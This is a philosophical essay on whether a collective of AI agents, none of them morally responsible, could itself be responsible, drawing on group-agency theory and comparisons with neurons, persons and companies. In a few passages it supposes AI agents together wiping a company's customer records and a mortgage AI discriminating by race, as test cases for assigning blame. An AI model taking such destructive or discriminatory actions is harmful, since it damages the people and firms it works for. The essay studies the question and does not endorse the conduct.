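# Can AI agents that are not responsible form a collective that is? The comparison with neurons and persons

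## What it takes to be responsible, and when a group is an agent

Someone is morally responsible if they are a fit target of praise or blame for what they do. Adults ordinarily are, unlike babies, cats and thunderstorms. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether organized groups, such as companies, courts and states, can also be responsible, over and above the people in them. A newer version of the dispute concerns groups whose members are not people. A person can deserve blame even though their every thought depends on neurons, none of which can deserve it. Some conclude that a group might likewise be responsible although none of its members is, and that a collective of AI systems might be such a group. This is called the compositional argument. Judging its conclusion requires knowing what makes anything responsible, and when a group itself acts rather than just its members.

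### Causing a harm and deserving blame for it

Suppose a hurricane tears the roof off a school, and the contractor who built the roof had knowingly used bolts that were too short. Both the hurricane and the contractor are causally responsible for the damage, since the roof would have stayed on without the hurricane or with long enough bolts. Only the contractor is morally responsible, since it makes sense to blame him but not the hurricane.

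What does the contractor have that the hurricane lacks? The philosopher Christian List offers three conditions for what he calls fitness to be held responsible. As List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, sets them out, they are:

- Moral agency: the thing in question is an agent, can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and can let those judgements guide what it does.
- Relevant information: it has the facts it needs for such a judgement, or could reasonably get them.
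- Free choice: it has the freedom and control that its choices require.

Moral agency is the most important condition. Rocks and hammers fail it because they do not act. Many animals act in pursuit of goals, but they cannot ask whether what they are about to do is wrong, and List gives this as the reason people do not hold them responsible. The information condition excuses people whose circumstances prevent them from knowing the relevant facts. The contractor, for example, would not be responsible if the supplier had mislabelled the bolts in a way that no reasonable check would catch. The free-choice condition excuses a person who moved because of a spasm or who had no other option. List acknowledges a dispute here and leaves it open. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that someone can be responsible without having had any alternative, and List commits himself only to the view that responsibility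 requires freedom of some suitably qualified kind.

The conditions trace back to "Responsibility Incorporated", Philip Pettit's 2007 article in *Ethics*, through a 2011 book he wrote with List. In the article, Pettit argued that corporations can be responsible. According to *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?*, an article on corporate moral agency, he required autonomy, normative judgement and the capacity for self-control, and both defenders and critics of corporate responsibility appear to accept those requirements. The two sides disagree about whether any corporation meets them.

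That makes List's version a reasonable place to start, though he assumes, rather than argues, that the three conditions are jointly sufficient. None of them requires having experiences, and List thinks that groups have none. Anyone who believes that only things that can feel blame should be blamed will want to add a fourth condition.

The first condition depends on what philosophers call reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognize reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. If someone tells the contractor that the bolts will not hold and that children sit under the roof, he can take this as a reason to stop. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, borrows Pettit's word "conversable" for agents that can be challenged in this way and can offer a justification in return. A cow is not conversable, because it cannot respond to arguments. An agent can also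 respond to some kinds of reasons without responding to moral ones. A chess program, for example, changes its move when the position changes, but nobody judges its character by how it plays.

### When a group is an agent

A moral agent must first be an agent, and List requires little for that. An intentional agent has states that represent how things are (roughly, beliefs), states that specify how it would like things to be (goals or desires), and the ability to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals in line with its beliefs. His example is someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. Even a thermostat can count as a minimal case, because it has a temperature reading, a target, and control over the heating.

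Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, proposes a slightly stricter test, which requires an agent to keep pursuing its goal across widely varying circumstances. A sunflower reliably turns to follow the sun, but Pettit does not count it as an agent because it adjusts only to the angle of the sun. He contrasts it with a robot that sets fallen objects upright on a table. The robot has to register whether an object is a cup or a bottle, near or far, and adjust. The thermostat probably fails this test too. The stricter test is more useful for groups because it distinguishes things that are easy to confuse.

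A group agent is an organized collective that has its own aims and judgements and acts on them. A crowd is not a group agent. List imagines a freak accident in a town centre. Pedestrians converge in a way nobody could have foreseen, a stampede starts, and people get hurt, though the pedestrians, the police and the local government all did nothing wrong. The pedestrians together caused the injuries, but there is no agent beyond the individual pedestrians, and List concludes that nobody is responsible, just as nobody is after a natural disaster.

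People who cooperate are harder to tell apart from a group agent. List (2023), in *Do group agents have free will?*, classes two friends carrying a sofa downstairs as joint action, which rests on shared intentions, and fishermen agreeing to spare a shared stock as collective action, which need not. In both cases he takes the agents to be the individuals. An example from Pettit best explains why. Some people on a beach see a child in danger in the water, form a human chain and save the child. Nothing about the group settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the same people had been out hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff edge. One can only guess what plan such helpful individuals would have come up with. A company has what Pettit describes as a plan for making plans. It has standing procedures for working out what to do as circumstances change, and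 these survive changes of staff, so there is usually an answer, within limits, to what the company would have done in a different situation.

A sceptic can accept the contrast and still regard talk of what a company wants as a manner of speaking. Anthony Quinton, for example, argued in 1975 that ascribing a belief to a group is always an indirect way of ascribing it to the members. List replies with an argument from the philosophy of science. Economists explain the behaviour of firms by treating them as agents that maximize expected profit, and one school of international relations treats states similarly. If group agency is indispensable to these explanations, we may provisionally take it to be real, as physicists do with electromagnetic fields that they never observe directly.

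The weak point in List's argument is the claim that we "cannot do without" the group-level explanation. Lars Moen, whom List cites, argues that nobody can adequately explain strategic behaviour among a group's members without looking at the individuals. List replies that we may need to look at the individuals for some purposes and still need the group-level explanation for others. That seems right, but it leaves his conclusion as provisional as he says it is.

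### The ferry company

Being an agent does not make a company responsible, any more than it makes a cat responsible. But List thinks some companies also meet the other requirements for responsibility. They can have procedures for judging their own conduct and acting on the result, such as compliance departments and ethics committees. They can find out the likely effects of their actions at least as well as a person can. And they have real alternatives, as when a board considers a safer course and rejects it.

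Control is the trickier part. List's test is whether the company's intention makes the difference to what happens. It does if, other things being equal, the action would not have occurred without the intention, and if, with it, the action would still have occurred in slightly different circumstances. The attitudes of individuals often fail this test, because the company would have done the same even if one director had thought otherwise.

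Pettit, and List after him, illustrate the stakes with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that flooded and capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987. The disaster killed 193 people, according to the British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015). Justice Barry Sheen, who led the inquiry, accused the owners, Townsend Thoresen, of "staggering complacency" and a "disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Judge Blames ‘Sloppiness’ in Ferry Wreck*.

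The details of the case support him. The UK P&I Club reports in *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise* that the company's standing orders said nothing about opening and closing the bow and stern doors. Its ferries had left port with doors open at least five times before. Management knew about some of these incidents, but the captains of the other ferries did not hear about them.

Yet by List's account, nobody was legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. The law required a liable individual before it could give any weight to the organization's sloppiness. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap. Treating the company itself as responsible would close it.

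List argues that even if responsibility gaps are bad, it doesn't follow that companies are responsible. There may be harms for which nobody is responsible, and it would be wishful thinking to expect a culprit for each. The company itself has to meet the three conditions. The philosophers' version of the ferry disaster also simplifies the real case. List has to stipulate, for the sake of argument, that no individual did wrong, whereas Sheen singled out the captain, the first officer and the assistant bosun for special blame.

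### A decision that every member rejects

A company acts only when its people act, so one could still suspect that its responsibility is just the sum of theirs. List argues against this partly with a puzzle about voting.

The board of a firm has to decide whether to install a safety device. The directors agree that the firm should install it (S) if and only if three things are true: the danger is serious (P), the device is effective (Q) and the firm can bear the cost (R). In symbols, S ↔ (P ∧ Q ∧ R). With three directors, the judgements might fall like this:

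| | P: danger serious | Q: device effective | R: cost bearable | S: install it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Director B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Director C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | no (0–3) |
| Board, deriving S from its votes on P, Q and R | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each director is consistent, rejecting one premise and therefore the device. But each premise wins two votes to one, so a board that recorded the majority view in all four columns would accept P, Q and R, deny S, and contradict the rule it started from. The board can avoid this by using the premise-based procedure, in which it votes only on the premises and accepts whatever follows from them. It then decides to install the device, although all three directors think it should not.

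The board could instead vote on S directly and leave the device out. But it could not then defend the refusal, because the premises that entail the opposite each have majority support. Formal results on the aggregation of judgements show that this problem is general. For some patterns of votes on logically connected questions, a democratic group can stay consistent only by overruling a majority on at least one question.

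Suppose instead that all three directors think the device is effective and the cost bearable, but the danger trivial. Each again rejects S, so the last column still reads no, no, no. This time the board rejects P as well, and does not install the device. The directors' verdicts on S are the same in both cases, but the board's decisions are opposite. No formula could therefore yield the board's judgement on S from the directors' judgements on S alone. One also has to know what they think about the premises and how the board combines their votes. In List's terms, a group's attitude on an issue is not generally reducible to its members' attitudes on that issue. The board's judgement is still fully determined by all the votes and the procedure together.

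So a group's judgement can differ from that of every one of its members, but the members may still be responsible for the outcome. The directors are adults who know what the vote is for and can object to the procedure. List allows that individuals share responsibility for what a group does when they knowingly and voluntarily carry out its decisions, authorize them or design the organization, and a director who votes on the premises does at least some of this. All three directors would escape responsibility only if nobody could be responsible for an outcome without having voted for it, which is doubtful. List notes that one might argue that a member who abstains for strategic reasons does not avoid responsibility so easily.

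Pettit goes further and includes the members' participation in his account of human group agents. People who work for a company acquiesce in it rather than serve it by reflex, and they know roughly what they are contributing to. Each of them can in principle answer for that contribution. This holds even for a worker who takes the job to avoid starvation, whose participation Pettit calls involuntary but still intentional.

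The vote supports the claim that a group can reach a judgement, and perhaps commit a wrong, that belongs to none of its members. It does not support the much bolder claim that a group can be responsible when none of its members is capable of being responsible for anything. A defender of the part requirement, the view that a whole can be responsible only if at least one of its parts is, can accept the example and reply that the board weighs reasons only because the directors do. A referee put a similar worry to List, who answered that what counts is whether the organization as a whole responds to reasons, whatever the mechanism. He may be right, but an example in which every member is a competent adult cannot settle the question, and all the familiar companies, courts and states are examples of that kind.

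### Groups without people in them

AI has made a different kind of group possible. An AI agent is a running copy of an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools (such as a web browser or a program for running code) and some form of memory. An AI collective consists of several AI agents that exchange information and contribute to a common result, whether or not one of them directs the others. List counts sufficiently autonomous AI systems as intentional agents. He sees no barrier in principle to their being moral agents as well, though in 2021 he did not claim that any existing system was one. He also describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence in which people are the hardware. Computer scientists have written a great deal about systems of many agents, but by his account they have written mostly about how the agents interact and less about whether the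 whole becomes an agent itself. Philosophers have begun to study related questions. The programme of the Institute for Ethics in AI's Oxford workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), opened with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group agent made up of humans and AI can be blameworthy. The question here is whether a collective made up only of AI agents could be morally responsible if none of those agents is responsible for anything, an assumption that not everyone will grant.

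## The argument from neurons to persons to groups

Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because she could not be bothered to read the label. She deserves blame for it. Everything she thought and did depended on billions of neurons, but none of them was careless, and it makes no sense to resent a neuron for firing or not firing. The part requirement says that a whole can be responsible only if at least one of its parts is, so it looks false of persons, the most familiar responsible things.

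The compositional argument starts from cases like this and has a weak and a strong form. The weak form only uses persons as a counterexample to the part requirement. The strong form adds a claim about why persons are responsible, and concludes that an AI collective with the right organization would be responsible too. The strong form needs much more support, but it is easy to think one has accepted it after accepting only the weak form.

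### A counterexample to the part requirement

The weak form has two premises and draws two conclusions from them:

1. Some persons are morally responsible for some of what they do.
2. No part of a person is morally responsible for anything.
3. So there are responsible wholes without responsible parts, and the part requirement is false.
4. So the fact that no member of a group is responsible does not, by itself, show that the group is not.

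Write R(x) for "x is morally responsible" and y < x for "y is a part of x, and not the whole of it". The part requirement is then

∀x [R(x) → ∃y (y < x ∧ R(y))].

This claim is universal, so a single responsible thing with no responsible part makes it false. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. A sceptic who thinks that nobody is ever responsible will reject premise 1, but that view leaves no question about whether AI collectives can be responsible.

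Premise 2 is easier to attack. Perhaps the nurse's brain is the responsible part of her, and the rest of her body is its equipment. But then the brain is a responsible whole, so under the part requirement it needs a responsible part of its own. If that part is the frontal lobes, they need one too, and so on. No part can appear twice in this chain, because each is only a part of the one before. So if the nurse has finitely many parts, the chain must end in a responsible thing with no responsible part, which the requirement forbids. If the part requirement were true, then, nothing made of finitely many parts could be responsible for anything.

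This regress makes it unnecessary to decide which part of a person is responsible. Whatever the smallest responsible thing is, its own parts are not responsible, so it is a counterexample to the claim that only responsible parts can form a responsible whole. The chain could go on forever only if matter were endlessly divisible, and it would be odd if the nurse's guilt depended on that.

One reply is to exempt things that have no parts. Descartes thought the mind was indivisible, and someone who agrees can end the chain with an immaterial soul. This position is consistent, and for people who hold it, the question about AI collectives becomes whether one has a soul.

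An easier reply is to narrow the requirement to groups, so that a group is responsible only if at least one of its members is. The nurse is then no longer a counterexample, because she is not a group and her neurons are not her members. The narrowed rule also avoids the regress, because it places no condition on what the members themselves consist of. But this reply needs to explain why groups must have responsible parts if persons don't. Most of the serious criticism of the argument consists of attempts to explain this.

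The weak form proves very little about any actual group. An airliner can fly even though none of its parts can fly by itself. This refutes the claim that a flying machine needs a flying part, but it does not show that a heap of airliner parts can fly. Likewise, ten thousand cats in a field include no responsible member, and by step 4 this alone does not settle whether the cats are responsible as a group. They are not, because they do not form an agent.

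The weak form shows that a whole can be responsible even if none of its parts are, because persons are such wholes. It does not show that a responsible group without responsible members is even possible. It only removes one argument that such a group is impossible. Someone who dismissed responsible AI collectives purely because no AI agent is responsible needs another reason, and there may be many.

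### Minds made of mindless parts

An airliner's parts fit together in a way that the heap's do not. The idea that a mind also depends on how its parts fit together is older than the study of neurons. David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), reported that when he looked inward for a self he found only particular perceptions, such as heat or cold, love or hatred. He compared the soul to "a republic or commonwealth". Ties of government hold the members of a republic together, and it remains the same republic while its members, and even its laws, change. In the same way, Hume thought, a person can change their character and ideas and still be the same person.

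Hume compared the mind to a commonwealth to explain what makes someone the same person over time, not to defend the idea that groups can be responsible. The comparison would not have helped much with that, because a commonwealth's citizens are responsible agents and a mind's perceptions are not.

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, tried to explain how mindless parts could make up a mind. One of his examples is a child building a tower of blocks. A process he calls Builder starts other processes, including Add, which adds a block. Add relies on processes that find a block, get it and put it in place, and the process that gets it relies on others that grasp and move. Minsky calls all of these "agents", though each is far simpler than an AI agent in today's sense. Builder itself only switches other processes on and off, but together with everything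 it switches on, it seems to know how to build a tower.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the same idea to stop a regress much like the one above. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he argued that we can explain how a person recognizes a face by supposing that there are observers inside the person, as long as each is stupider than the person or observer it helps to explain. An inner observer as clever as the person would explain nothing, because it would need an observer of its own. Dennett instead replaced the clever observer with a committee of duller ones, and each of those with a committee of even duller ones, until the remaining jobs were so simple that a machine could do them. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), he extended the idea to free will and responsibility, arguing that people can be free and responsible even though they consist entirely of cells that are in effect tiny mindless robots.

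If this is right, the nurse's capacity to be responsible may itself be made up of separate processes. One retrieves what she learned about checking labels, another registers that she has not checked this one, and another could have held back her hand. The nurse can ask whether she is doing wrong, even though none of these processes can.

Both writers thought that only some arrangements would work. Minsky insisted that the simple processes must combine in very special ways. His subject was also intelligence, not responsibility, and a chess program may be intelligent without being open to blame. Still, this kind of account suggests a stronger argument. If organization is what turns neurons into a responsible person, it might also turn other parts into a responsible whole.

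### From organization to responsibility

The strong form makes that explicit:

1. Persons are morally responsible, though none of their neurons is.
2. They are responsible because of how their parts are organized. The organization enables them to act, to judge their options by moral standards and to control what they do, and responsibility requires nothing further.
3. Anything whose organization gives it the same capacities is therefore fit to be responsible too, whatever its parts are.
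4. AI agents could form a collective with such an organization, even if none of them is responsible for anything.
5. So a suitably organized AI collective would be fit to be responsible, though none of its members would be.

If "suitably" only means "organized in whatever way makes a thing responsible", the conclusion is trivially true. It has content only if one can describe the organization without mentioning responsibility, for example by using List's conditions of moral agency, relevant information and free choice. Whether premise 4 is true then depends on how AI collectives work. Premise 2 is a philosophical claim, and it fails if persons are responsible because of something that organization alone cannot provide. The usual candidates are free will, a certain kind of history and consciousness.

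Nobody in the literature on groups seems to have stated this argument for AI collectives, so the five steps are a reconstruction. Philosophers have stated pieces of it for companies. The comparison with neurons appears most plainly in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility* (Baddorf 2016). According to Baddorf, philosophers such as Kendy Hess, David Copp, List and Pettit think that a group's responsibility doesn't reduce to its members' responsibility, just as yours doesn't reduce to that of "responsible" neurons. Baddorf disagrees with them because he thinks that an important kind of responsibility requires consciousness. Bryce Huebner's *Macrocognition* (2014) makes a similar argument about minds. It argues that a human mind is itself a coalition of many specialized systems, so a group might have a mind if its organization is similar in the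 ways that matter. But having a mind is not enough to make a group responsible.

In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) give the fullest defence of something like premises 2 and 3. They describe beliefs, desires and control by their function in producing an agent's behaviour, argue that rational agency requires only states with those functions, and then look for such states in companies. Their example is Acme, an imaginary maker of industrial chemicals that aims to be profitable and environmentally responsible. Acme adopts a plan for a new product line. If the clean version turns out to be ruinously expensive, Acme might well weaken its environmental commitment, and if customers love it, Acme will probably start to advertise it. Acme's commitments respond to facts and to one another, much as a person's do. They also guide what the staff do at work, even where the staff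 disagree with them or have never thought about them.

Björnsson and Hess also argue that companies can have equivalents of guilt and indignation. They claim only that if this strategy shows that companies have beliefs and desires, it shows that they have these attitudes too. They rightly admit that some readers will take this result as a reason to reject the functional account of moral agency. A reader who is more confident that no company can feel guilty than that only function matters can use the first belief to reject the second, and could respond to the strong form of the argument in the same way.

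Companies are closer to brains than the picture of a board taking votes would suggest. Hess (2014), in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, describes company decisions that no member makes as a whole. Imagine that Acme's operations have begun to damage the environment. Information about the damage builds up in the company's files, and various costs mount. One department after another makes a small adjustment to deal with its own part of the problem. Over time Acme may return to good environmental practice, although no member intended this or noticed it happening. On Hess's account, members can act on the company's commitments without knowing it, as long as they would have acted differently without those commitments.

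This sounds much like neurons. But the members Hess describes are human agents, and her definition of a corporate entity requires a group of them. Björnsson and Hess likewise say that a member of such a company has chosen, consciously or not, to let the company's commitments shape what she does. An argument for AI collectives has to apply the same structure to groups without human members, and neither work shows that the structure holds for them.

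Baddorf cites the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand flight from Auckland into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, which killed everyone on board. The autopilot's route had changed, and the pilot would almost certainly have avoided the mountain if anyone had told him. Airlines commonly passed on such changes by word of mouth shortly before take-off, and investigators found that it was no particular person's job to tell him. Perhaps the airline was guilty although every individual was innocent. But the individuals were innocent in the way you are innocent of a burglary you had nothing to do with. They were all capable of guilt, like the directors who voted on the safety device, so Erebus leaves open the same question as that vote.

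### The parallel between companies and AI

List offers a different argument for premise 3, which compares companies directly with AI systems instead of relying on the brain. Both are non-human, pursue goals, and make decisions with serious consequences, as when a firm closes a plant or an autonomous system trades on a financial market. We can therefore ask whether each can weigh moral considerations, and whether it can bear responsibility or some human must always bear it instead.

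List's case for treating the two alike begins with tests of agency. Dennett proposed that something is an agent if we can make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as one, so that the behaviour becomes "usefully and voluminously predictable". Volcanoes and the solar system fail this test because we can predict them better using physics, but firms and some robots pass. List sees a similarity to Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which a computer passes if an observer takes it for a human in conversation. Both tests depend on how a system behaves, regardless of what it is made of.

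List tentatively holds that AI systems could become moral agents. He concludes from this that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have engineered it to be a moral agent, or if some arrangement transfers the liability to somebody else.

The parallel can also be used to argue against responsibility. As List notes, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that neither robots nor collective agents are morally responsible. Their view is consistent with the parallel, which supports only treating like cases alike.

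The strong form needs a responsible group whose members are not capable of responsibility, and neither half of the comparison provides one. Companies have responsible members, and a single AI system, as List discusses it, is not a group. An AI collective is both a group and an AI system, but even if organized people can form a responsible agent and organized software can be one, it does not follow that organized AI agents can form one. List's work makes it harder to object that AI agents are the wrong material, but it does not show that a collective of them would have the right organization.

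### The fallacies of composition and division

Some people will suspect that the argument rests on an elementary mistake about parts and wholes. The fallacy of composition is to infer that a whole has some property just because each part has it, for example that a table is invisible because each of its atoms is. The fallacy of division is to infer that each part has some property just because the whole has it, for example that each soldier in a large army is large. But some inferences of both kinds are sound, depending on the property. If every tile in a floor is red, the floor is red, and if the whole floor is in Belgium, so is each tile.

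Unlike redness, moral responsibility can evidently belong to a whole when it belongs to none of its parts. It is the fallacy of composition to infer that the nurse is not responsible because none of her neurons is, and the fallacy of division to infer that at least one of her neurons must be responsible because she is. A critic also commits the fallacy of composition if they argue simply that no AI agent is responsible, so no collective of them can be. Adding the part requirement as a premise makes the argument valid, but persons are counterexamples to that premise.

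The weak form commits neither fallacy. It takes as given that the nurse is responsible and her neurons are not, and shows that both can be true, without deriving her responsibility from anything about her neurons. The strong form, if stated carefully, also avoids them because it appeals to how the parts are organized. Its risk is a weak analogy, in which an AI collective resembles a person in some respects but not in the ones that matter for responsibility. A careless version would commit the fallacy of composition, for example by arguing that a team of AI agents weighs reasons because each agent does, or that the team will refuse to cause harm because each agent refuses when tested alone. These inferences fail because a team can ignore a warning that every member would have heeded.

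Critics of the comparison between companies and AI sometimes come close to the same mistake. In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) imagine an AI system that approves mortgages in a racist pattern because a racist programmed it. The programmer later gives up his racist beliefs, but the system carries on as before. They claim that a group, by contrast, would stop acting in racist ways if all its members gave up their racist beliefs.

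Inferring "the group has reformed" from "every member has reformed" is a step from parts to whole, and it needs support. They offer some by arguing that reformed members would begin to remove racist policies. But members would do so only if they could see what the policies do. A bank could go on using an old formula that unfairly turns down black applicants even if no one on the staff held a racist belief or knew what the formula did. On this point, the description of Acme, whose commitments shape its members' work whether or not the members are aware of them, seems truer to how large organizations behave.

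### Velasquez on where corporate acts begin

Those who think that groups are never responsible in their own right do not usually argue from the part requirement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* traces the dispute to a deeper disagreement about whether facts about individuals can, at least in principle, explain everything that groups do. Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, has argued since 1983 that facts about individuals leave nothing for the company itself to be responsible for.

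In his view, responsibility for a deliberate act belongs to whoever originates it. To originate an act, someone must form the intention, perhaps with others' help, and carry it out through bodily movements they directly control. A company has no mind with which to form an intention and no body to move directly, but its employees have both. So employees originate the wrongs that people ascribe to companies, and the blame belongs to them.

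The nurse is not a counterexample to this. She formed an intention and moved her own hand, while her neurons intended nothing. Velasquez can accept every line of the weak form because his account of responsibility applies to persons but not to neurons or companies.

His account is more open to challenge over the idea of direct control. The nurse's control of her hand also runs through parts, from the motor cortex down the spinal cord to the muscles. We presumably call it direct because none of those parts can decide whether to act. An employee can refuse, resign or call a newspaper, so the company's plan is carried out only if he decides to do his part. This distinguishes a company from a body, but it may not distinguish an AI collective from one. If the collective's AI agents cannot originate acts in Velasquez's sense, then the act originates in the collective, or in the people who built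 and deployed it, or nowhere. Velasquez would no doubt deny that the collective has a mind, but he would need a further argument, since he could not point to members who had the intention, as he can with a company.

In a later article, Vikram Bhargava and Velasquez grant companies all the capacities that their defenders claim for them, but still argue that companies are not to blame. They argue that if some of the employees behind a wrong are responsible for it, the company has an excuse, because it could not help doing what its members made it do. They compare the company to a person who cannot avoid committing a crime because an evil neuroscientist has tampered with his brain.

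The comparison with neurons is most useful against this objection. The evil neuroscientist is separate from the person being manipulated, whereas the directors in a board meeting are part of how the company deliberates, as the nurse's neurons are part of how she does. The nurse is not excused by saying that her neurons made her do it. Interference from outside a company's own ways of deciding would excuse it, and Hess draws the line roughly there. If someone imposes a belief on a company in violation of its existing commitments, she counts the belief as external, like one that a person acquires through brainwashing or hypnosis.

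That also partly answers another complaint in the article, that theories of corporate responsibility leave no room for excuses. Bhargava and Velasquez imagine that a mole planted by a foreign official caused an oil spill at BP, and that BP's policies had nothing to do with it. BP is then surely not responsible, and they ask what we had been wrong about when we thought it was. On a view like Hess's, we had been wrong about whether the spill came from BP's commitments.

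Their argument is stronger where no individual is responsible for a harm. It does not follow that the company is responsible, even if it intended that harm. In their example, a mafia don plans to murder a rival at a wedding. Before he can do it, his toddler picks up a gun, thinking it is a toy, and shoots the man dead. The don is not guilty of the murder, even though he wanted and planned the death, because his plan did not cause it. A causal link is not always enough either. If you beg a hot-tempered friend to punch a barista and he does, you are responsible for egging him on, but it does not follow that you are responsible for the punch.

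The same standard ought to apply to AI collectives. Suppose several AI agents together wipe a company's customer records, and their shared planning file contains the line "clear old records". That line is not enough to attribute the deletion to the collective. The plan must also have guided what the agents did, and the deletion must not have resulted from, say, two agents misreading each other's messages.

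Bhargava and Velasquez conclude that companies are a bad model for AI because an AI system, unlike a company, does not consist of agents or act through them. They remark that nobody worries about sacrificing a computer chip's interests to the machine's. In 2019 that was a fair description of the mortgage program and the self-driving car they had in mind, but it does not fit AI collectives, which do act through agents. Their reason for setting the corporate comparison aside therefore does not apply to such collectives. Claims about these collectives must also meet the demand to show how the whole's intentions produced the members' acts.

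### Ludwig on what group talk means

Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher of language and action, denies that there is a group agent to hold responsible in the first place. In two books on collective action (2016 and 2017) he argues that sentences about what groups do are, once one spells them out, about what their members do. Take "The neighbours lifted the piano". It could mean that each of them lifted it alone at some time or other, or that they lifted it together. Write N(x) for "x is one of the neighbours" and let e stand for an event. Simplified, the two readings are:

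- Each alone: ∀x [N(x) → ∃e (e is a lifting of the piano ∧ x is an agent of e)]
- Together: ∃e [e is a lifting of the piano ∧ ∀x (x is an agent of e ↔ N(x))]

On the joint reading, there is one lifting, and its agents are all the neighbours and nobody else. Neither formula includes an extra agent called "the group". Ludwig extends the treatment to institutions by adding the roles that people accept and the authority that some have to act for others. On his account, a bank's foreclosure on a house consists only of certain people acting in certain roles.

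No similar analysis works for persons. If we replace the neighbours with the nurse's neurons, the joint formula is false of everything she does, because no neuron is the agent of anything. We have to mention the nurse to describe what she does, whereas if Ludwig is right, we can describe what the bank does without mentioning the bank. So someone who accepts Ludwig's analysis can agree that persons are a counterexample to the part requirement and still think that we shouldn't look for responsibility in groups.

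Defenders of group agents often reply by citing decisions that no member supports, such as a board's decision to install a safety device against the judgement of all its directors. *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, an article in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, treats such cases as strong evidence for an agent over and above the members. These cases need not trouble Ludwig, since he can describe them as three people voting under a rule they all understand. Björnsson and Hess point out that "Acme has this goal" does not mean the same as "Acme's members have this goal". That is true, but it defeats only a crude version of the translation, which replaces "Acme" with "Acme's members" and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

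Tallant and Pouryousefi give another reply in *From Trust to Corporate Agency*. They observe that theories of trust generally require whoever we trust to be a moral agent, and that people talk and act as if they trusted companies. They take this to support the view that corporate agents are real. But it shows at most that we treat companies as moral agents, and we could be wrong to do so. People also confide in chatbots, and that doesn't show that chatbots are moral agents.

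A better reply is that describing events at the level of the parts does not by itself clear the whole of blame. If neuroscientists could explain every movement of the nurse's hand by describing her neurons, without mentioning her, she would be no less to blame. Ludwig can answer that the neural description contains no agents, so there is nobody else to blame, whereas a description of a bank's staff includes many people who could be blamed.

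AI collectives fall between those cases. AI agents are agents in List's undemanding sense, so the joint formula fits them well enough: there was one deletion of the customer records, and these AI agents were its agents. But if none of them is a moral agent, the translation lists only agents that cannot bear the blame. Ludwig would presumably conclude that nothing in the collective is responsible. That conclusion is coherent, and it is correct if the translation leaves nothing out. The translation would leave something out if the collective had standing judgements of its own that explained the deletion and would have led it to delete the records another way if the first had failed. Whether the collective has such judgements depends on how it works, which analysing sentences cannot settle.

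### Understanding right and wrong through the members

David Storrs-Fox accepts that groups can be culpable, but his explanation would exclude a collective made up only of today's AI agents. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, he says that companies, unlike dogs, understand moral matters because they consist of people who do. Boeing builds planes through its employees, and it can recognize through them that it has cut too many corners.

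Storrs-Fox proposes a mechanism for this step, so it need not be the fallacy of composition. He also adds a condition that a group is culpable for a particular act only if it could apply its moral understanding to that act. In a company staffed by both humans and AI agents, he argues, this happens only if humans play a suitable part in bringing about the act, and their presence elsewhere in the company is not enough. He also notes that many philosophers think current AI systems cannot understand moral matters. If they are right, a collective made up only of such systems would have no members capable of moral understanding.

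Storrs-Fox offers a rival explanation of the cases used to defend the view that companies can be responsible. Defenders of that view think Boeing is responsible because of how it is organized, while Storrs-Fox thinks the organization matters because it connects Boeing's acts to people who can tell right from wrong. The two explanations mostly give the same results for human companies, which have both the organization and the people. They give different results for AI collectives, where the strong form of the compositional argument requires that organization be enough for responsibility even without such people.

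The nurse understands right and wrong although none of her neurons does, so understanding does not always come from parts that already have it. Storrs-Fox can accept this and still ask for one example of a group, as opposed to a brain, that understands right and wrong when none of its members does. A company is not such an example, because its members are people who understand right and wrong.

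## Whether free will, origin or consciousness makes persons responsible

One premise of the strong form of the compositional argument is that persons are responsible purely because of how their parts are organized. On rival accounts, the nurse who did not read the label deserves blame because she acted of her own free will, because nobody engineered her character, or because she can feel what it is to have done wrong. If one of these accounts is correct, an AI collective could be extremely well organized and still not be responsible.

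### No neuron is free

A neuron fires when the signals reaching it push its voltage past a threshold. It has no choice about this, and neither does any other cell in the nurse's body. Some people conclude that she had no choice either. The comparison with neurons then counts against the responsibility of persons instead of for the responsibility of groups.

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky defends a view of this kind in *Determined* (2023). He traces an action back from the neurons that fired a second earlier to that morning's hormone levels, and then to adolescence, childhood, the womb, genes and the culture of one's ancestors. Each stage resulted from earlier ones, and nobody chose where the chain began. Sapolsky challenges believers in free will to find a neuron whose activity was independent of this history.

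Concluding that no person is free merely because no neuron is free commits the fallacy of composition. A nurse can read a label even though none of her neurons can. Sapolsky has a better argument that does not rely on this inference. If the present state of the nurse's brain and surroundings determines what her neurons do next, and her neurons determine what her hand does, then that state determines what her hand does. He grants that large collections of simple parts can do surprising things. But he thinks a brain's cleverness does not free anyone from the causes of their actions, because each neuron in it still works like any other neuron.

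Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen reached a similar view in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* (2004). They argue that legal responsibility officially depends only on whether the offender was generally rational, and that brain science does not threaten this test. But they think people's wish to see offenders suffer depends on a belief in a freer kind of will, and that brain science will gradually undermine this belief. They recommend punishing only to bring future benefits, such as deterrence.

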